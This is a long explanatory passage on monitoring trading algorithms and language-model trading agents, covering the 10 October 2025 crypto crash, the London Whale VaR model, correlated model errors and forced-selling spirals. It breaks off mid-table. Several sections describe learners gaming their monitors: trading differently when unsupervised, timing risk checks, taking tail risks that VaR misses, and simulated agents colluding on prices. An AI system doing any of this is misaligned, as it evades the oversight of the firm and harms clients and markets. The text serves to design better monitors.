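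Crypto prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025 after headlines about a trade war, and liquidations wiped out a record $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the exchanges' risk engines could learn.

The dispute about the data concerns Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and three tokens that its customers could use as collateral. USDe is designed to stay at one dollar. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana, and their owners can redeem them at an official ratio. All three fell much further on Binance than the assets behind them. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* lists the lowest prices that day:

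| Token | Lowest price on Binance | Lowest price of the underlying asset |
|---|---|---|
| USDe | $0.65 | $1 (its target) |
| WBETH | $430.65 | $3,435 (ether) |
| BNSOL | $34.90 | $168.79 (solana) |

The lows may not have come at the same moment, but the gaps are too large for the timing to matter much. Ten WBETH tokens were worth about $34,000 at ether's lowest price and about $4,300 at WBETH's own. A customer who had borrowed $15,000 against them was insolvent at WBETH's price, even though the tokens were worth more than twice the loan at ether's. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports that USDe barely moved on Curve, another trading venue, and that Binance valued collateral at its own spot prices.

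Binance's margin-lending service calculated the price of WBETH using an index that gave a 20% weight to the token's dollar price on Binance. The other 80% came from the token's price in ether on Binance, multiplied by ether's dollar price (Binance, 2025). Both components relied on trading in WBETH on the same exchange, so they were not independent checks on each other. Chitra points out that centralised exchanges usually carry out liquidations on their own spot markets. Forced sales of a token could therefore lower the index used to value everyone else's holdings of it, and trigger more forced sales.

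Binance had already seen the weakness and announced on 6 October that it would switch to the official redemption ratios for WBETH and BNSOL to reduce this risk. After the crash on 10 October, it brought the change forward to 11 October.

Binance argued in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) that the bad prices did not cause the crash, because the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and the severe mispricing began only after 21:36. It later added that about 75% of the day's liquidations had already happened by then, according to cryptonewz's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026). The timing is good evidence that the indices did not start the crash, but it does not show that they were harmless afterwards. Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose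 collateral had lost value because of the mispricing, and its total compensation later exceeded $328 million. Binance blamed the deviations on thin trading and slow rebalancing between exchanges, and MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026) adds that the indices gave too much weight to Binance's own order books.

The 75% figure comes from a company with an obvious interest in it, and outsiders cannot easily check it. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) explains that Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, so researchers have to infer them from other data.

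Binance responded by valuing the tokens by something other than their price on its own exchange. It used redemption ratios for WBETH and BNSOL, and The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that it also put a "soft price floor" under its index for USDe. These changes stop a brief gap in trading from bankrupting solvent customers, but they risk overvaluing tokens that have lost value for good. A redemption ratio is a promise by the issuer, and if the issuer cannot keep it, the market price may be right and the ratio wrong. Similarly, with a floor at $0.95, a risk engine would value a million USDe at $950,000 even if nobody would ever again pay more than $0.65 for one.

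A better option for a trading firm is to give the monitor a second price from a different venue and have it raise an alarm when the two prices diverge. A gap between $0.65 on one exchange and nearly $1 on another would not show which price is right, but it is enough reason to block new orders and suspend automatic selling. The firm needs to know where the second price comes from, since a data vendor may take it from the same exchange. Even if the second price is independent, the firm may be unable to trade at it in a crisis. On 10 October, fees on the Ethereum network rose so far that traders could not move funds quickly between exchanges, so a firm with its tokens on Binance might not have been able to sell them at the better price elsewhere.

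A learner might also train on the false prices. It could then learn to place orders that would profit if WBETH again lost 87% of its value and recovered within the hour. Before a restart, the firm would have to remove those prices from both the learner's and the monitor's training data.

### When both systems have the wrong position

A learner and its monitor may share a record of what the firm owns, as well as price data. The events of 10 October show how such a record can become wrong without any error in the firm's software.

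If the price in Chitra's example drops 12% before the risk engine can close the position, the trader has lost $1,200 on a deposit of $1,000, leaving a $200 shortfall. An exchange normally covers such shortfalls from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes the positions of traders who are winning and uses part of their profits. This is called autodeleveraging. Most exchanges start with the traders who have the highest profit multiplied by leverage. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that recovering the money later is often infeasible in crypto, so the exchange has to apply a fixed rule immediately.

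Hyperliquid, a partly decentralised exchange, did this on a large scale. Chitra counts 34,983 forced closures across 19,337 accounts, worth $2.1 billion, within 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a similar total of $2.047 billion and places the main episode between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short, and that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from the winners than it needed to cover the gap. That excess is less certain than the number of closures because it depends on reconstructing what would have happened otherwise. Chitra, who works for the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, also had to revise an earlier version after critics objected to how it measured the winners' losses.

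Suppose a learner holds $10 million of bitcoin, hedged by a $10 million short position in perpetual futures. Bitcoin falls 15%, which is within the range of losses for the largest coins that day. The hedge has earned $1.5 million, which puts it near the front of the queue, and the exchange closes it. The firm now has $8.5 million of unhedged bitcoin, although its learner sent no order. If the learner and the monitor both calculate positions by adding up the learner's own orders, both still count the hedge. Another 10% fall would cost the firm $850,000, but the monitor predicts almost no change.

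The monitor should therefore read positions from the exchange instead of relying on the learner's record. But the exchange's record can also fail. Between 21:18 and 21:51, a slowdown in Binance's transfer system caused some customers to see balances of zero, although no funds were missing. A monitor that relied on the display might have calculated that the firm had no collateral left. The firm needs both records, and it needs the earlier rule that when data is in doubt, the monitor blocks new orders and leaves any selling to people.

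### Shared models and people: the London Whale

When the people who take a risk also build the tool that measures it, their assumptions affect both the trades and the measurements. They also have a reason to prefer lower readings. The best-known example is the chief investment office of the American bank JPMorgan, which held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind its largest positions the "London Whale". People, not software, made these trades, but the bank relied on a model to measure their risk.

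*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) puts the losses at no less than $6.2 billion by the end of 2012. In January of that year, the office exceeded its own value-at-risk (VaR) limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised the limits while the office waited for approval of a new VaR model that its own staff had developed. When the new model came into use at the end of January, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

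The portfolio itself had not become safer. Its net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The bank's own review, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that the new model's developer had never built a VaR model. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data by hand from one to the next. The review also found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended result is 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%. This halved every change, which made the market seem calmer and lowered the VaR. Nobody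 can attribute the whole drop to this error, because the new method was also supposed to give lower figures than the old one, which the office considered too conservative.

At JPMorgan, the faulty formula did not choose the trades. The same error could do more damage in a firm that uses a learner. Suppose the learner and the monitor both use the same function to calculate volatility, and the learner sizes its positions so that the portfolio moves by about 1% a day. If the function returns half the true figure, the learner takes positions twice as large as it should. The portfolio then moves by about 2% a day, but the monitor reports the intended 1%.

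### What independence requires

The obvious remedy is to have someone else build and run the monitor. ESMA's test for independence requires the risk function to be outside the trading desk and have the authority to challenge a trader.

The EU's RTS 6 supports this by requiring firms to separate the tasks of trading desks from those of supporting functions. It makes the risk function mainly responsible for the firm's annual self-assessment, which senior management must approve and internal audit, where there is one, must review. In ESMA's view, a firm that outsources risk management to a vendor, or to another company in its own group, still needs someone inside the firm who helps set the pre-trade limits.

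JPMorgan's chief investment office built its own VaR model, and a Model Review Group outside the office approved it. Although the reviewers were independent of the traders, they relied on the office's own evidence. According to the bank's review, the group concentrated on the method and on test results that the office had supplied, asked for only limited backtesting, and did not compare the new model's output with the old one's.

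In February 2012, the bank's "comprehensive risk measure", a separate calculation of possible losses over a year, showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. According to the Senate report, the office's senior market-risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". The final loss was close to that figure, but this was partly luck, and one year's outcome cannot confirm an estimate of extreme risk. Still, the bank had a second estimate that did not share the first one's error, and nobody with enough authority acted on it. The office also breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

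These details suggest two precautions that take little effort. A firm can run an old risk model beside its replacement for several months and investigate any large gap before switching, especially when the new model brings a unit back under a limit it has just exceeded. Someone from outside the unit can also recalculate a single day's figure from the raw data, without using the unit's code. This check would have had a good chance of finding the error in the faulty spreadsheet.

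People working separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students did so without talking to one another, and quantitative analysts often have the same degrees, textbooks and former employers. Independent reviewers also tend to know less about a learner, because the people who understand it best are usually those who built it. A risk officer who has to ask them how it works will tend to adopt their view of what can go wrong. RTS 6 allows for some of this reliance by requiring compliance staff to stay in continuous contact with the firm's technical experts. A sensible compromise is to let the developers explain the learner and propose faults to test, while the risk function chooses the data, sets the thresholds and decides whether the monitor passes.

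### Shared history

Two systems trained on data from the same years will lack examples of the same market conditions, even if separate teams built them with separate code. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On 15 January 2015 it stopped without warning, and the euro lost more than a tenth of its value against the franc that day. The currency broker FXCM reported that its customers owed it about $225 million because they had lost more than their deposits.

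If a learner and its monitor had both trained only on the years with the floor, the learner would have treated buying euros near 1.20 francs as almost free of risk. If daily volatility in those data was 0.2%, the monitor would have put the one-day 99% VaR of a €100 million position at about €470,000. A 15% fall in the euro would have lost €15 million, 32 times as much. The monitor would certainly have detected the fall when it came, but it could not have flagged the position the day before.

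The firm can train the monitor on a longer history or on other markets, for example on earlier currency pegs that broke, and can add invented scenarios. This is the best available protection against conditions that neither system has seen, and in this case it would have been enough to ask what would happen if the central bank reversed its policy. But people invent scenarios from what they remember or can easily imagine, and the learner's developers have probably thought of the same ones. Some instruments also have little history to add. And a monitor trained on very different markets will raise more false alarms, because much of what is normal for the learner will differ from the monitor's training data.

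### Language models that make the same errors

Trading agents can also share training through a common language model. Xia and colleagues describe TradingAgents, a research system in which agents with different roles find trades, set position sizes and control risk. A firm can easily build such a system on one base model, with different instructions for each agent. The firm may tell the risk agent to be cautious, but if the base model misreads a clause in a bond contract, the trader and the risk agent are both likely to misread it.

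Using two different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and in a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when from different providers.

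The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a monitor's miss rate. It excludes questions that only one model got wrong, which are the ones where a second model is useful. The figure still matters for a firm that treats agreement between two models as confirmation. When both models are wrong, comparing their answers reveals a problem only if the answers differ.

Accurate models also agree often simply because they are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

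similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. Suppose each model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly. Both are right 81% of the time, and they match by chance on a wrong answer another 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, the similarity is 0.087 / 0.187, or about 0.47. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.)

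Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers to questions with known solutions. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' actual accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. A firm that replaces both its trader and its risk agent with better models may therefore see fewer errors overall, but both models may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

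Neither study tested a trading monitor. Exam questions have fixed answers, and a risk agent can look at positions and limits that the trader didn't consider in its reasoning. The results are a good reason to doubt that two language models fail independently, but they provide no figure that a trading firm could use to calculate joint failures.

Later work suggests that a risk agent may also give up a correct view. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which several language-model agents worked on a task together. Once one agent appeared to have authority, agents later in the chain consistently dropped plans that complied with the required standards and adopted that agent's position. In group discussions, the majority tended to prevail even when the moderating agent had started with the opposite view. These tasks did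 not involve trading either, but the arrangement resembles a risk agent that reads the reports of four enthusiastic analysts before it decides.

A firm can reduce these problems by choosing a risk agent from another provider, giving it the positions and market data first, and recording its verdict before it sees the trader's arguments. The firm should then measure how many of the trader's actual errors the risk agent catches, because a high score on general tests is weak evidence that it will catch them. These steps don't make the two agents' errors independent, and Kim and colleagues' result for accurate models suggests that changing providers may help less as models improve. A fixed cap on exposure isn't trained, so it doesn't share blind spots that come from training. It limits the loss if the trader misreads a bond contract, though it can't read the contract to catch the mistake.

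### A shared objective

A monitor can have its own data, builders and training and still miss a harm because nobody asked it to look for one. If the learner maximises the firm's profit and the monitor watches for the firm's losses, both judge an action by the same account. Neither registers a cost that falls on clients or on the rest of the market. (A learner can also exploit weaknesses in how the monitor measures risk, which is a different problem.)

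Collusion is the clearest example, because it raises profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators had private information about an asset's value. Each speculator was a separate program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. The programs could not send messages to one another, and nobody told them to cooperate.

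Large orders move the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for everyone who knows that value. The speculators therefore earn most as a group if each trades less than it would under competition, but each has an individual reason to trade more. The programs nevertheless learned to hold back, and earned more than they would have by competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that this happened in two ways.

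When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned to deter each other from trading heavily. They traded small amounts as long as the price behaved as expected. If one of them traded heavily, the price moved, and the others responded by trading heavily too, which wiped out its gain. The programs coordinated by reacting to the price, whereas human conspirators would talk to each other.

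Heavy random trading hides such moves, so the threat no longer works. The programs still ended up trading too little, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program tries a large order and loses money because of a random price move. It lowers its estimate for large orders and rarely tries one again, so the estimate is seldom corrected. If a large order succeeds by luck, the program repeats it and soon corrects its estimate. Errors caused by bad luck therefore last longer than errors caused by good luck, and programs that share this bias all trade too cautiously. The market becomes less competitive and prices contain less information, even though no program threatens any other.

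A monitor that protects the firm from losses would rate both groups of programs as very healthy. In a hypothetical case from FMSB, two dealers use learning agents to make markets in corporate bonds. Suppose each dealer would charge clients 0.03% of a trade's value under competition, but the agents drift to 0.05%. On $500 million of trades a month, a dealer's clients pay an extra $100,000. The dealer's profit rises, its drawdowns shrink, and every order stays within its limits. The monitor might even allow the agent larger positions because of its good record.

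These simulations used a few simple learners in a stylised market. They show that learning programs can reach such an outcome without communicating, but not how often this happens in real markets, where competitors come and go and run different software. Similarly, Huang and colleagues report that simulated sellers run by language models sometimes began keeping prices high without any explicit channel for coordinating. Telling the agents not to collude was often not enough when collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. Forbidding collusion in a trading agent's instructions is therefore weak protection.

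The remedy is to have the monitor measure something besides the firm's own account. It can compare what clients pay with what other dealers charge for similar trades, and raise an alarm when the margin grows without a matching rise in volatility or hedging costs. Validators can also test the learner in a market simulator by adding a rival that suddenly trades more aggressively. If the learner retaliates at a cost to itself and then returns to its old behaviour, it has probably learned to deter competition with the threat of retaliation.

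That test will not find the timid learners, which do not retaliate. For them, validators can force a copy of the learner to place larger orders or quote narrower spreads in the simulator. If the copy earns more, the original had wrongly learned to avoid those actions and was missing profit as a result. Fixing this problem benefits both the firm and the market. Removing a learned threat, however, lowers the firm's profit, so the risk function may need to set this part of the monitor's objective even if the business objects.

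A single firm's monitor also has data on only part of the market. It has no access to what rivals' learners have learned, and it cannot measure what spreads would be if everyone competed. If all dealers in a bond have drifted to a spread of 0.05%, comparing one with the others will show nothing unusual. An exchange or regulator that can see every participant's orders is much better placed to notice the drift, although it will not know why each learner behaves as it does.

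## When the learner adapts to its monitor

A learner searches for the most profitable behaviour within its limits. If a limit rules out one kind of risk, the most profitable behaviour left may carry another kind that the limit does not measure. This can happen even if the learner has no information about the monitor, and it requires no intent to deceive. JPMorgan's chief investment office lowered its reported VaR by changing the VaR model, whereas a learner lowers its measured risk by changing its positions.

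In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. For a monitor, the regularity is that strategies with low measured risk usually have low real risk. This may hold for strategies selected without regard to the measure, but it holds less well for those selected for high profit and low measured risk, because some of them achieve both by taking risks that the measure leaves out.

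A shared blind spot can exist before the learner's first trade, and better data or separate developers may reduce it. A monitor with its own data and developers and no errors in its code can still fail through Goodhart's law, because the learner creates a blind spot as it adapts to the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of ordinary failures but only 10% of an unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 5% of the learner's failures, the monitor misses about 5% of all failures. Because the monitor keeps blocking strategies that fail in the ordinary way, the learner shifts toward strategies that fail in the unusual way. Once these account for half of its failures, the same unchanged monitor misses more than 45% of the total.

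### A bet with no measured risk

Suppose a bet gains 1 on 99.5% of days and loses 250 on the rest. On average it loses money:

0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 250 = −0.255

The 99% VaR ignores the worst 1% of days. This bet loses on only 0.5% of days, so its 99% VaR shows no loss. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. Half of those outcomes are losses of 250 and half are gains of 1, so the average is −124.5. Selling insurance against a market crash has a similar payoff, with a small premium on most days and a rare, very large loss.

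The bet has about a 29% chance (0.995²⁵⁰) of going a year of 250 trading days without a loss, in which case it shows a profit of 250 and no drawdown. A sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 that earns 0.25 a day would make about 63 in the same year, so a learner that ranks strategies by last year's results will rank the bet higher. If the learner has ten independent candidate bets of this kind, the chance that at least one goes the year without a loss is over 96%.

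Counting VaR exceptions doesn't reveal the bet. It has four or fewer losing days in 99% of years, so it lands in the Basel green zone more often than a correct model does. Expected shortfall doesn't reveal the bet either if the firm estimates shortfall from a year without a loss. Four years of data would almost always include a loss, but a bet that loses on only one day in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of going four years without one. A longer history therefore mostly changes which bets go undetected.

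### An investor under a VaR limit

The tail bet is a bad bet that looks good by luck. But *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) showed that a VaR limit can increase the worst losses even when the investor knows every probability and makes no mistakes.

Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed future date. The investor can trade continuously and without cost, in a market where every risk has a price. The VaR limit adds one condition:

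P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 1%, the probability that the investor ends below the floor must be at most 1%, but the condition does not limit how far below.

In an example with three possible outcomes, an investor starts with $100 and has utility equal to the logarithm of final wealth. The VaR limit requires final wealth of at least $90 with 99% probability. In the last column, a limit on expected loss replaces the VaR limit, and protection against all shortfalls below $90 may cost at most 62.5 cents today.

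| Outcome | Probability | Price today of $1 paid only then | Wealth with no limit | With VaR limit | With expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 90% | 86.25 cents | $104.30 | $103.10 | $102.30 |
| Slump | 9% | 11.25 cents | $80.00 | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| Crash | 1% | 2.5 cents | $40.00 | $39.50 | $65.00 |

Insurance against the crash costs 2.5 times its expected payout, compared with 1.25 times for the slump. The cheapest way to meet the VaR limit is therefore to insure only against the slump. The investor pays for this insurance by accepting a little less wealth in the other two outcomes, which increases the loss in a crash from $60 to $60.50.

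Basak and Shapiro proved this for a general market. Whatever the investor's preferences, the uninsured outcomes are the worst ones, and their total probability is exactly α. In their numerical cases, losses in these outcomes were only 1% to 10% larger than for an investor with no limit.

A limit on expected loss changes the incentive because every further dollar lost in a crash counts against the limit. The investor buys partial insurance even for the worst outcomes and loses less in them than an investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro found that losses under the VaR limit were between about 1 and 16 times as large as those under the expected-loss limit, depending on the settings. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and an α of 5%, they were nearly twice as large when the expected-loss limit was 1% of initial wealth. These figures do not carry over directly to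 expected shortfall, because the expected-loss limit counts losses below a fixed floor and weights them by the price of insurance.

The model also predicts that as wealth falls towards the uninsured region, the VaR-limited investor buys more stock than an investor with no limit would, to try to get back above the floor. An investor under the expected-loss limit never does this. A monitor can therefore watch for positions that grow as losses approach a limit.

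Price jumps in real markets can weaken the result. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that jump risk pushes the investor towards insuring every outcome. But it also finds that an investor who underestimates jumps will break the VaR limit, and a learner trained in calm years may well underestimate them.

### A network that stopped hedging

Limiting an average loss works only if the average is taken mainly over bad outcomes. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained neural networks to hedge a call option that a dealer had sold. The training data were 400,000 simulated price paths based on the behaviour of the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The risk measure was the training objective rather than an outside limit, and the networks did not keep learning after training.

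When a network minimised the average of the worst 5%, 10% or 15% of outcomes, its positions closely followed the standard hedge, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The correlation was −0.27 when it minimised the average of the worst half. That average includes many outcomes that are not especially bad, so good results among them can offset a few extreme losses. Instead of hedging, the network mostly placed bets that earned 1.37 on average, on an option priced at 3.16, but could lose very large amounts.

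*Deep Hedging* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, a learned hedge is the sum of a true hedge and a part that only seeks profit. Its remedy is to train the network in a simulated market with the average profits removed. François and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, because the network trained to minimise losses in the worst half of outcomes still speculated, although its bets did not meet the formal definition of arbitrage. In a later test with different hedging instruments, *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) found no sign that the learner was exploiting gaps in the risk measure. Such speculation can therefore be avoided, but a firm should test for it each time it changes the objective.

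### Training with the monitor present

A learner that trains with its monitor switched on learns about the market and the monitor together. The learner in the section on shielding holds $30 million of a stock under a $40 million cap. Whether it proposes to buy $10 million, $20 million or $500 million, the shield reduces the purchase to $10 million, so all three proposals earn the same profit. If the training method credits that profit to the proposal, the learner has no reason to prefer the smallest. It may never learn how much to buy without the cap, and if the cap fails, a $500 million order would go through.

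The learner can also come to depend on a control that works better in training than in the market. Suppose a simulated stop-loss always sells a falling stock at exactly 2% below the purchase price. The learner can treat $1 million as the most that a $50 million position can lose. If the real price opens 10% below the purchase price, the position loses $5 million. The training data contained no losses of that size because the simulated stop-loss always sold at 2%.

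How a learner responds to a monitor's corrections depends partly on the training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed reinforcement learning in which a supervisor sometimes replaces the chosen action. Some common algorithms ignored the replacements, while others learned, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that reduced their reward. In trading, a learner of the second type might learn that holding assets with stale prices earns more, because their drawdowns reach the monitor late.

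A learner can also exploit the timing of checks. If a firm measures risk only at the close and penalises the learner for high readings, the learner can earn more by holding a $100 million position all day and selling it just before the close. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls this the absent supervisor problem. In its test, a program moving through a small grid can detect whether a supervisor is present, and is penalised for taking a shortcut only when one is. Its reward therefore gives it no reason to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Suggested remedies include inspections at random times, which a trading firm can easily adopt.

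*Parenting* (2019) gave a similar program feedback only on actions that a supervisor saw, so actions taken unseen earned no reward. In 96 of 100 trials, the program kept its good behaviour when the supervisor was removed, and in the other four it ran into a wall. This is encouraging, but the test took place on a grid with one shortcut, which offers far fewer ways to misbehave than a market does.

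A firm can train the learner partly in a simulator with the monitor switched off, so that its data include the losses the monitor would have prevented. The firm should also record the positions the learner proposed before the monitor changed them. If the gap between proposed and approved positions keeps growing, the learner is relying on the monitor more, even if the positions it holds look the same.

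### TradeArena: true, false and hidden risk reports

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, May 2026) measures this gap using TradeArena, a test system that records what a trading agent proposes, what a risk gate changes, and how the simulated market fills the orders.

The first test compared a rule-based agent with and without the gate, which capped the size of its positions. Over 30 simulations with three synthetic assets, the agent returned 40.6% with the gate and 46.5% without it. The largest drawdown was 2.5% with the gate and 3.0% without. Results on real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether depended on the period. Over five years the agent returned 13.6% with the gate and 7.5% without, but over four overlapping two-year periods the average return was 9.0% with the gate and 25.5% without. Since the agent followed fixed rules, this test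 shows how a gate affects returns and drawdowns, but not how a learner adapts to one.

A second test used five language models, which made 52 weekly decisions on the same three real assets. The gate was always on, but the information the models received about it varied. With true reports, each prompt described how often the gate had recently cut or blocked the model's trades. With placebo reports, the same fields contained invented values. In the hidden condition, the prompts omitted the reports. Xue did not retrain the models, so they could adapt only to the contents of their prompts.

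| Model | Positions cut by the gate (true / placebo / hidden) | Return (true / placebo / hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 119 / 120 / 113 | −23% / −31% / −31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 / 128 / 121 | −31% / −21% / −25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 113 / 116 / 121 | −13% / −27% / −31% |
| GLM-5 | 120 / 117 / 115 | −31% / −31% / −29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 129 / 141 / 144 | −17% / −27% / −27% |

Hiding the reports led to more cuts for three models and fewer for two. For four of the five, the gap between proposed and approved positions late in the test was smaller with true reports than with hidden ones. Xue also found that, with true reports, the gate intervened in 100% of weeks in the first quarter of the test and 69% or 77% in the last. This drop is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because the models were proposing smaller positions by the end in all three conditions.

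Each combination of model and report ran only once, so the returns are especially unreliable. Xue reports that Gemini with true reports lost 19.9% in another experiment, compared with 30.8% in this one. That difference is larger than the difference between true and hidden reports for four of the five models. The models also ran through Poe, an intermediary service that may have changed their prompts or answers.

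False reports of severe risk made all three models tested propose smaller positions, and two of them earned about nine percentage points less. A false alarm sent to the learner can therefore do damage even if the monitor never blocks an order.

### Remedies and their costs

Using several measures gives the learner fewer ways to take risks that the monitor misses. The measures should rely on different information, since a bet can look harmless under both VaR and expected shortfall if they are calculated from the same loss-free year. For the tail bet, the most useful addition is a stress test that uses the contract's terms to calculate what the firm would owe if the market fell 20%. That figure does not depend on whether a crash has happened recently. A limit on total position size helps for the same reason. A learner can still find risks that every measure misses, and each new measure adds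 false alarms.

The firm can also keep some limits out of the training signal. The learner then receives no penalty for approaching them and no record of their alarms, so it has less chance to adapt to them. Many language-model trading systems instead feed past results into later risk decisions. Of the 20 systems that Hua and colleagues compared, nine treat risk management as a core function, but only two have an explicit gate.

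It is difficult to separate the learner from the monitor completely. A blocked order earns nothing, so the learner can learn which orders the monitor blocks. Developers can also leak information about the monitor by rejecting each version that triggers it and training another. If the monitor misses 5% of bad versions and the developers try 20 independent bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The firm should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve at least one test for the final version.

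Periodic reviews can find adaptation after it happens. If the learner's VaR used to vary between $400,000 and $900,000 under a $1 million limit, and now stays at $990,000 most days, reviewers should examine its holdings. Basak and Shapiro's model predicts a similar cluster, with many outcomes exactly at the floor, none just below it and a few far below. A learner with good forecasts also has reason to use its full allowance, so clustering doesn't prove there is a problem. A review of positions near the limit would miss the tail bet, whose measured risk is zero, so reviewers should also examine the strategies with the highest profit relative to their measured risk.

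The main objection to hiding limits is that the learner will hit them more often, and each hit can cause a costly, needless stop. Xue's results give this objection some support, since three of the five models had more cuts, but they come from single runs of models that were not training.

Whether the firm should tell the learner about a limit depends on what the limit measures. A cap on order value directly restricts what the firm wants to restrict, so the firm can disclose it with little harm if the learner stays just below it. VaR and most health signals measure danger only indirectly, and a learner that trains against them can make them less informative, so the firm should keep at least some of them hidden. It can reduce how often the learner hits the hidden limits by giving it a simple position limit set well inside them.

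## When many monitors act at once

A monitor can protect its own firm exactly as intended and still make a crisis worse for everyone, including that firm. If several firms hold the same shares, one monitor's emergency sale lowers the price, which pushes the next firm past its loss limit, and its monitor sells too. Such a forced-selling spiral needs three conditions:

- The firms' positions overlap, so one firm's sale causes losses at the others.
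- The market is thin enough for a sale to move the price noticeably.
- The limits are close together, so the fall caused by one sale is enough to breach the next limit.

### Three firms and one share

Suppose firms A, B and C each hold $100 million of the same share. A's monitor sells the firm's whole position once the share has fallen by 3%, B's does so at 5% and C's at 7%. Each sale lowers the price by another three percentage points. Bad news lowers the price by 3%, so A's monitor sells. That brings the fall to 6%, which breaches B's limit. B's sale brings it to 9%, which breaches C's limit, and C's sale brings it to 12%.

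The price then recovers to 3% below its starting point, which is all the news justified. If each firm sells at the average price during its own sale, the three lose $22.5 million between them, compared with $9 million if nobody had sold. The table shows what happens when one of the conditions fails.

| Case | Lowest point of the shared price | Combined loss after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor sells | 3% down | $9 million |
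| All three conditions hold | 12% down | $22.5 million |
| B and C hold unrelated shares | 6% down | $4.5 million |
| Each sale moves the price by only one point | 4% down | $9.5 million |
| B's limit is 8% and C's is 10% | 6% down | $10.5 million |

Removing any one condition stops this spiral after the first sale, but a firm can't rely on any of them staying absent. Unrelated portfolios become related when a firm with losses in one market raises cash by selling in another. Liquidity tends to disappear when firms need it most. Limits that are far apart help against small shocks, but news that cuts the price by 11% breaches all of them at once.

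The firms' incentives make the problem worse. A has the tightest limit and loses $4.5 million, while C has the loosest and loses $10.5 million. C therefore has a reason to set its limit below A's next time. If every firm tightens its limit in this way, a smaller piece of bad news can start the spiral. A could have prevented the episode by not selling, but its monitor has no data on the other firms' positions or limits. If the news had worsened, A would have borne the loss.

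### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with quantitative models suffered unprecedented losses. Press reports put their month-to-date returns between −5% and −30%. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, tried to work out why. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy on US shares as an indicator.

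Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to how far each was from the average. The purchases and short sales are equal in value, so the market's overall direction should matter little. The strategy earns money when prices reverse and loses it when they keep moving the same way, as they do while a large fund is selling. It follows a fixed rule and does not learn.

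| Day | Return without extra borrowing | Return with $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | about −4.6% |
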